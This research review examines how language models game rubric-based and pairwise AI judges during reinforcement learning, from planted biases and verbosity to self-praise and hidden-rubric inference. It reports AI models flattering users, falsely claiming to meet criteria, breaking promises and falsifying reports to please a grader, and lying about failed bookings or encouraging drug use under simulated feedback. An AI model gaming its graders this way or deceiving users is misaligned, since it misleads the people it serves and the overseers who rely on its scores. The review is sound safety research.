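The last column measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (one with a rubric score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If 20 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 poor answers do, the odds are 32/68, or 0.47. The odds ratio is then 0.53, as it was for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

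A feature spreads faster when it appears in good answers, because training rewards the quality of those answers as well as the bonus for the feature. Suppose four answers have rubric scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the feature adds a bonus of 0.5. If the best answer has the feature, the rewards are 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +1.60. If the worst answer has it instead, the rewards are 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. That answer only ties for first place, with an advantage of +0.76, and training equally reinforces the other top answer, which lacks the feature. The feature therefore spreads about twice as fast in the first case.

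This would explain why self-praise took so long to appear, but six runs are weak evidence for a general rule. The order isn't perfect either, since favoured words on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest start. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which the researchers use to explain why two set-ups showed no hacking. The odds ratio and how common the feature is probably both matter. A policy can only learn to exploit a bias that its answers sometimes trigger, and it learns sooner if those answers would have scored well anyway.

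Hacking is hard to spot by eye because the biases that a policy learns to exploit first are the ones that look most like good work. For example, the favoured phrase on HealthBench was an invitation to "feel free" to ask more, which is a normal way to end a reply to a worried patient.

Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured words went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The researchers think this was because the format was hard for a small model to write. When they asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the favoured words every time but the format only 66% of the time. Doubling the bonus to 1 made hacking start earlier, at step 70 instead of 91 for the favoured words on HealthBench and at step 262 instead of 301 for the format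 on VerInstruct, but it didn't make the format spread faster.

Hacking that began late could still be severe. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With a bias for warm tone or favoured words, the policy still improved slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4 respectively. With a bias for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, well below its starting score. Self-praise also did the most damage on IFBench, a test of instruction following, where the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge to compare answers to general requests, often barely moved. The researchers guess that this judge rewarded some of the same features. If so, a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the problem.

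The planted bonus was worth half the rubric scale, and real biases are probably smaller and less consistent, so a developer can't use the step numbers to predict when trouble will start in an ordinary run. The comparisons between biases are more useful, because every main run used a bonus of the same size.

### Praise for the user and for the answer

Self-praise and flattery were on the list because developers had already seen them in real training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics, many of them for creative writing and emotional support. In early runs that concentrated on a few abilities, reward jumped suddenly with no real improvement. When they went through the answers with suspiciously high scores, they found that the model repeatedly flattered the user and praised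 its own answers.

Models exploited the judge with two kinds of praise. They opened by complimenting the user's question ("This is a great question"), or they complimented their own answer, for example by calling it "a well-structured and comprehensive response" or adding a note that it followed the latest guidelines. Both tricks take no effort and don't depend on the question, so a policy that learns either one can use it everywhere.

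The rubrics may have encouraged this. Under one of them, the judge rates an answer's "relational efficacy", which includes a genuine and empathetic connection with the user, along with its insight and rhetorical artistry. A judge can mistake a compliment for empathy, and without a firm test for "insight", it may accept an answer's claim to be insightful. Huang and colleagues then gave any answer with either trick a reward of zero. They report that training became stable enough to run for longer, but don't say how common the tricks were before or after.

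Mahmoud and colleagues cite similar behaviour from another project, where models trained to follow instructions wrote long evaluations of their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a version aimed more directly at the criteria. As training on RubricHub prompts went on, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the rubric asked for. For example, the model might write that it has "derived the formula step by step" without giving any steps. The judge then makes two of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, treating absent content as present and matching on the topic.

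By step 600 of that run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. Some of these answers may have deserved full marks, but because their rubric scores were identical, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still separate them.

### Can a model work out a rubric it never sees?

Developers normally hide the rubric from the policy, which might make it harder to game. Researchers at Fulcrum, which studies AI agents, tested how much a capable model can learn about a hidden rubric from scores alone (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Rubric Optimization*).

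An agent wrote instructions that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used to write poems on set topics. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each poem against a hidden rubric based on a particular poet's style. The agent saw the poems and their scores but never the rubric. It could revise its instructions until it had used up its budget of scored poems. The researchers then tested its final instructions on new topics. They ran each agent three times on each of five rubrics.

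The results are scaled so that 0 is the score with no guidance and 1 is the score of a model that can read the rubric. On average, the agents got closer to 1 as their budgets grew. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with small budgets, but it gained nothing from the largest one and ended up scoring about the same as Opus 4.6.

In one of Fable 5's runs, for example, the rubric rewarded poems in the manner of John Milton. It was the hardest of the five rubrics. The agent first tried several broad styles. Generic "skilled poet" instructions scored 3.3, free verse 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then compared the features of high- and low-scoring poems, added the promising ones to its instructions, and tested some changes that should have lowered the score. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap to a model that could see the rubric. The agent used fewer than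 half of the 1,000 scored poems it was allowed.

So keeping the rubric secret gives little protection against a capable agent that can ask for scores. The experiment made the rubric fairly easy to work out, though. The rubrics gave partial credit for each feature, so every correct guess raised the score a little, and one rubric applied to all the poems. In ordinary training, the rubric usually changes with every prompt, and the policy doesn't plan experiments or look back over its results. The agents were also learning what the judge had been told to reward, not finding its mistakes. But the same procedure would work for a mistake, because an agent that sees only scores can't tell whether a higher score comes from the rubric or from the judge's error.

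### Does training teach a model to aim at the grader?

Simple habits could explain everything in the training runs so far. A policy can learn to end responses with "feel free to ask" without any notion that a judge exists. But a model could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. A developer who removes the reward for a habit can expect the habit to fade, whereas a model that tries to satisfy its grader would look for whatever the next grader rewards.

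The trouble is that both kinds of model behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The procedure had three steps:

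1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a world where the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task, without mentioning either preference, and compared what they did.

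A model that follows its developers should side with the leadership in both worlds, while one that follows the grader should change its behaviour when the grader's preference changes.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding assignment without breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke its word:

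| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the wider gap doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The late version could be made almost entirely honest, but apparently to satisfy the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

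The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, versions from later in training sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less over training when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so the later versions probably weren't just better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

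Models trained to cheat seem to show the same tendency more strongly. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two open-weight models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

All of this evidence comes from coding and agent tasks, where passing or failing is usually clear-cut. Nobody has yet run the same test on a policy before and after training with rubrics. The habits that Mahmoud and colleagues found can be explained without assuming that the model reasons about its judge, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to do much of that. For larger models trained on many kinds of graded task, the o3 results suggest that developers can't assume bad habits are the whole problem, since the model may also be reasoning about how it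 is judged.

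## What do models exploit when the rubric is applied correctly?

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward the worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. In the ibuprofen example, answer B gives a wrong dose and loses to the short, correct answer A only because the rubric penalizes false doses. Without that item, A would score 8/10 and B would score 10/10.

The judge applied every criterion correctly, but training on these scores would still make answers like B more likely. A stronger judge wouldn't help, because no criterion covers the dose.

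### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the medical run that used their strong judge. For each of 500 prompts, the panel of three frontier models compared an answer from the trained policy with one from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's majority vote produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

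When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities (the changes are rounded separately):

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

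Overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In ratings that covered all four runs, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Why rubrics mostly ask for content

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria into types. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%.

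| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
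| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers rose the most. They are probably the easiest criteria to meet, since "consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical question. They had only 8.4% of the weight but produced more than a fifth of the total gain. Specific statements, which require the policy to produce the relevant fact, rose much less, although they had about half the weight.

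It is hard for a rubric to cover the faults in an answer as well as it covers what a good answer should contain. A pharmacist could list most of what a good answer about ibuprofen needs in ten or so items, but could not list every way an answer can go wrong. It might tell the user to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, recommend another painkiller with the same risk, cite an invented study, or put the warning after a page about headaches. Each of these faults is absent from most answers, so a criterion for it would seldom separate one answer from another.

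A general item such as "contains no false statements" covers far more, but it breaks the usual rule that a criterion should contain all the information the judge needs. Writers who follow that rule therefore tend to write criteria about content. The rubrics in this case came from RubricHub, whose developers had also deliberately left out penalties.

Under such a rubric, a model can raise its score by writing more. Suppose each extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting another 2-point criterion and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers the false statements, ten extra sentences add an average of 4 points and one unpenalized error. In the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that longer answers met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53)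 but neither more nor fewer absence-based ones.

Longer answers can earn higher rubric scores even when the judge doesn't favor length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two families of models whose answers were about 230 and 520 characters long, and their average rubric scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. Among answers to the same question, though, longer ones scored higher because they tended to cover more of the criteria.

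Response length can still change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained without an explicit length limit in its later stages. On HealthBench Hard, with a deduction of about 7.8 points per 1,000 characters, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. Their responses averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, which implies that KMed-31B would have led by roughly three points without the deduction.

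Longer answers also contained more errors, though the evidence against them is weaker than the fall in the correctness rating suggests. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The panel's instructions based the correctness rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so an answer that doubles in length at the same error rate can lose marks. Counting errors seems fair for medical advice, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a long answer that is otherwise correct.

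### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues describe these findings as correlational. They didn't train a policy on a more balanced set of rubrics, they ran each set-up only once, and their reference judges were models. They found the same pattern more weakly on HealthBench, where the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. They note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why the answers declined less. A more likely reason is that HealthBench's prompts drew shorter answers, which grew to only 3,444 characters.

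Another group, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), repeated the main result in *Eat Your Precision*, training the same starting model on the same medical collection with a different judge. The trained policy's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's and won only 3.1% of comparisons judged without a rubric. They satisfied more presence-based criteria (35.3%, up from 20.3%) but fewer absence-based ones (37.2%, down from 40.4%).

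Ryu and colleagues explain this with recall and precision, two terms from the study of search engines. Recall is the share of the wanted content that an answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. A typical rubric score measures recall. In their medical run, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7% while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Giving the existing absence-based criteria more weight raised the win rate only to 8.5%, perhaps because most rubrics have few of them.

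*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes rubric gaming more to the way criteria are added up than to missing criteria. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, then tested on physicians' criteria that were not used in training and that check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The model's ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. A second judge, from the same family as the training judge, recorded a much smaller fall on the physicians' criteria, from 78.0 to 69.8.

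The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point, so changes that small are noise.

| Edit | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Add correct material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
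| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The needless test goes unpenalized because no criterion forbids it. The deleted advice is a problem with summing the criteria, which gives the most important one little more weight than any other. Having the judge read the same criteria and give one overall score raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.7. That recovers a little over a third of the loss, so summing explains only part of the problem.

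### Do judges without a rubric deserve to be the standard?

The claim that training made the answers worse depends on trusting judges that don't see the rubric, and those judges have their own biases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length moved it up the rankings by an average of 1.31 places. But a bias towards length would favour the longer, trained answers, so it can't explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the shorter, untrained ones.

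However, the panel did have some criteria. Its instructions defined five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told it to mark an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. The first kind of answer is close to what rubric training produces. The instruction is reasonable, but it amounts to a second, general rubric with much more emphasis on faults.

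Such instructions can change the result. Ryu and colleagues judged several of their policies twice, first with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and then with a set from the OnlineRubrics project. One policy, whose answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues didn't report the second test for the policy that was trained on an ordinary rubric and had won 3.1%, so its low win rate may also depend on the instructions.

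Judges with the same instructions can disagree too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare trained and untrained answers without a rubric, over three training runs per subject. The figures leave out ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers:

| Subject | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
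| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained answers were more complete and more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, so training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse.

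A judge without a rubric is therefore more useful for detecting possible gaps in a rubric than for deciding which answers are better. If its preference moves in the opposite direction from the rubric score during training, the rubric probably leaves out something that the judge's instructions include. To decide whether the omission matters, we need evidence from outside both, such as a count of false claims or the opinions of the people who will read the answers. All three projects relied on language models for these comparisons, so we don't know which answers patients or doctors would choose.

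### Could a longer list close the gap?

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that any fixed list is enough. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proved that for any finite set of criteria, some "true reward" exists that the criteria can't predict at all. Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores on n criteria and R the true quality of an answer. For some R that varies from answer to answer, every weighted sum of the criteria has zero correlation with R, and

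min E[(R − a₁c₁ − … − aₙcₙ − b)²] = Var(R)

where the minimum is over all possible weights a₁ to aₙ and constants b. The right-hand side is the error from ignoring the criteria and guessing the average quality every time.

For example, suppose a rubric's only criterion is "names the risk", and half the answers meet it. In each group, half the answers give the right dose, and true quality is +1 with the right dose and −1 with the wrong one. The average quality is then 0 in both groups, so the rubric score carries no information about quality.

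The general proof represents each criterion as a vector, with one coordinate for its score on every possible pair of prompt and answer, minus its average score. Two such vectors are at right angles when their covariance is zero. The n criteria span at most n dimensions, and with enough possible answers the whole space has more, so some direction is at right angles to every criterion. The proof takes that direction as the true reward. Adding a veto wouldn't avoid this. With n yes-or-no criteria there are at most 2ⁿ different sets of verdicts, so every rule for combining them is still confined to a finite number of dimensions.

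This threat is weaker than it sounds, because the proof constructs a worst-case true reward after the criteria are fixed, and that reward may be one nobody cares about. Fixing the criteria before knowing what matters is most realistic when a single rubric has to serve every task. A developer who settles on "clear, accurate and well organised" will later meet prompts where quality depends on a drug dose or the metre of a poem. Someone writing a rubric for one prompt already knows roughly what matters there and can choose criteria to match.

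The theorem still applies to a single prompt, as the dose example shows, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit whatever the criteria miss. Gupta and colleagues use the result to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, but they only conjecture informally that this avoids the problem. They also say that the theorems aren't meant to dispute how well fixed criteria perform in real settings.

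### Criteria that don't predict the outcome

A rubric can also include criteria that don't matter. The judge may then apply one of them perfectly, and the policy may really improve on it, without helping the person the system is meant to serve.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, looked for such criteria on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell a service to parents seeking partners for their adult children. They took 60 conversations between parents and human consultants, 25 of which had led to a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each score and whether the parent paid:

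| Dimension | Correlation with payment |
| --- | --- |
| Finding out what the user needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two dimensions correlated with payment at a statistically significant level after correction for testing seven at once. The total correlated less strongly than either of them, apparently because the other dimensions diluted it, though the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Removing memory from the total and doubling the weight on pacing to 40% raised the correlation to 0.35.

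If a developer trained a sales agent on the original total, it could earn reward by recalling details from earlier messages while still pressing for a sale too soon. The platform's own AI agent already showed roughly this pattern in a small pilot, scoring higher than the human consultants on memory (3.7 against 2.6) and lower on pacing (1.6 against 2.4). None of the agent's ten conversations led to a sale, but the researchers had picked the human consultants' conversations from completed sales, so the pilot can't show that pacing caused the difference in sales.

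In the main study, Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that memory is irrelevant to sales, not just badly measured by the judge. But nobody checked the judge's scores against human ones, and with so few conversations the study could easily miss a modest link. The link between pacing and sales may also run the other way, since a parent who already wants to buy makes any consultant's timing look good.

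Payment is also a doubtful measure of whether a conversation served the parent. In a separate set of 30 conversations that the researchers picked as successful, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. These conversations would score highly on a rubric reweighted to predict sales.

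## Are comparisons harder to game than scalar ratings?

Comparisons are probably not harder to game than scalar ratings in general. Models have learned to exploit both, and AI judges seem easier to distract when they see two answers side by side than when they rate each one alone. It also matters whether a developer collects comparisons once to train a reward model or has a judge compare answers throughout training.

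### Approval from users

A thumbs-up, like a sale on the matchmaking platform, records how somebody felt at the time and not how things turned out. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

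OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked helpful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

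It doesn't count in favour of comparisons either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. These users seemed to like the model. OpenAI doesn't report each measure separately, but the side-by-side preferences evidently weren't bad enough for it to stop the launch. It released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy.

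OpenAI later added such a check and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

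Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

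In a therapy scenario, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it steered users away from booking instead.

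Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so these results show what a model can learn from such feedback but don't measure how often real users would give it. Paid annotators should be harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. This protection is weaker when a single AI judge grades every answer, because the model doesn't need to identify its judge.

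Comparisons probably wouldn't have prevented the lies about bookings. A user choosing between "your flight is booked" and "the booking failed" would probably pick the first, because seeing a second answer still doesn't show them what happened.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Most RLHF projects already collect comparisons, and their reward models still fail when policies are optimized hard against them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this failure. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these pairs, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results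 with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the starting policy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

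Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold model's labels were always consistent, so inconsistent labelling can't explain the decline. The proxies learned from comparisons to approximate the gold model, and optimization exploited the errors in that approximation.

Training the policy directly on recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fits such methods well. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026)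 used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and still describes performance as levelling off or falling once optimization goes far enough.

In all these experiments, the comparisons were collected first, and the policy was then trained against a model that had learned from them. The results might differ with a judge that compares new answers at every training step.

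### What a side-by-side view magnifies

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily such a judge gets distracted. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judge models preferred. The judges either compared the two answers, in both orders, or rated each from 1 to 7. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a different style, and told it to keep the facts and even the mistakes unchanged. They counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

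| Style added to the losing answer | Flips when rating | Flips when comparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy and complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Exceptionally polite and agreeable | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Comparisons magnify small differences because the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen are equally good, but one sounds more confident and the judge slightly prefers confidence. The judge may give both a 5 if it rates them separately, but if it compares them, the more confident answer wins because they differ only in tone. The record doesn't show how much better the winner was, so this win looks the same as one over an answer that gave a dangerous dose.

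The judges could declare a tie, but they did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons between answers that a program had confirmed were equally good at following formatting instructions. When they rated the same pairs, they gave both answers the same score 84.6% to 93.2% of the time.

Some of the apparent robustness of ratings comes from their coarseness. If the rewrite lifts an answer from 4 to 5 and its rival also has a 5, the style has affected the score, but this doesn't count as a flip. A coarse scale can also hide small improvements. But coarseness doesn't explain all of the robustness. In another test, one of the two answers broke one to three formatting instructions. Both methods usually identified the better answer until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Accuracy then fell sharply for comparisons, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions,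 but stayed about the same for ratings.

GRPO can also undo the benefit of ratings. A slightly higher score for a confident tone can bring a large advantage, just as 0.02 points for a heading did in an earlier example. Ratings protect the policy from a small bias only when the scores are exactly equal. Rating answers separately doesn't guarantee that a judge can't be gamed. In the CHERRL experiments, a policy learned to exploit most of the biases that researchers had planted in a judge of single answers.

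People are distractible too. In the JudgmentBench follow-up, lengthening the weaker legal answers was enough to turn the lawyers' preference against the excellent ones.

### When judges prefer the model's version

Comparisons can also go wrong when the judge consistently prefers model-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as writer and judge. Depending on the writer-judge combination, the judge preferred the model's section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, even though it saw every pair in both orders.

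This problem was worse with rubrics, where the judge scored each section against model-generated criteria and the replacement won every time. The criteria listed claims, methods and results from the paper, so they rewarded sections that included everything and penalized deliberate omissions. The plain comparison sometimes let the judge prefer the more selective version. But the experiment changed both the format and the criteria, so we can't attribute the difference to either one.

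The researchers, who work at Meta, then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert sections scored higher. On papers that they had kept aside, the experts' average score went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 above it. The revised criteria rewarded economy and attention to the section's own job. Using rubrics of this kind, they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, looked for new criteria that the trained model failed, and trained again. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human originals score 10:

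| Qwen model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the model beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but it had picked up faults that the untrained model didn't have. The second round removed these faults, at least as measured by the second set of rubrics. On a separate story-writing task, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 while the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. A reward calculated by a program from features such as sentence length brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

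According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced an earlier version of this work in September, claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence for that claim is 38 blind judgements by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories.

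None of these judgements compared a model's text with an expert's, so the study assumes that the published sections are better. The 63.5% to 84.6% figure is an error rate only if that is true. One result gives the assumption some indirect support. Under the learned rubrics, human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers classed as well written and by only 0.37 on poorly written ones. If the rubrics simply detected human writing, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to differ.

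### Order, circles and moving anchors

Comparisons have some faults that separate ratings don't. For example, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose answer A's Bradley-Terry score is 0.5 higher than B's, so an unbiased judge would pick A 62% of the time. If a biased judge adds 1 to the score of the first answer it reads, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, close to the unbiased 62%. The bias adds a lot of noise, but a policy can't easily exploit it because it doesn't choose where its answer appears.

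A judge's comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other. Tripathi and colleagues found cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates fell slightly, to 8.5% and 6.0%.

Pairwise preferences can form a cycle, which lets a policy keep winning comparisons without improving. Suppose a judge prefers warm answers to plain ones, detailed answers to warm ones, and plain answers to detailed ones. A policy could move from plain to warm to detailed and back to plain, beating its previous style at every step. Fixed scalar scores can't reward every step of this cycle, because the score would have to rise each time and still end where it started.

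*Open Rubric System* compares each answer with an anchor from the same group of answers, all written by the current policy, so a win shows only that the answer was judged better than the anchor. If every answer in the group gives the same wrong dose of ibuprofen, the comparisons can't penalise the error, and the rubric may not even mention the dose.

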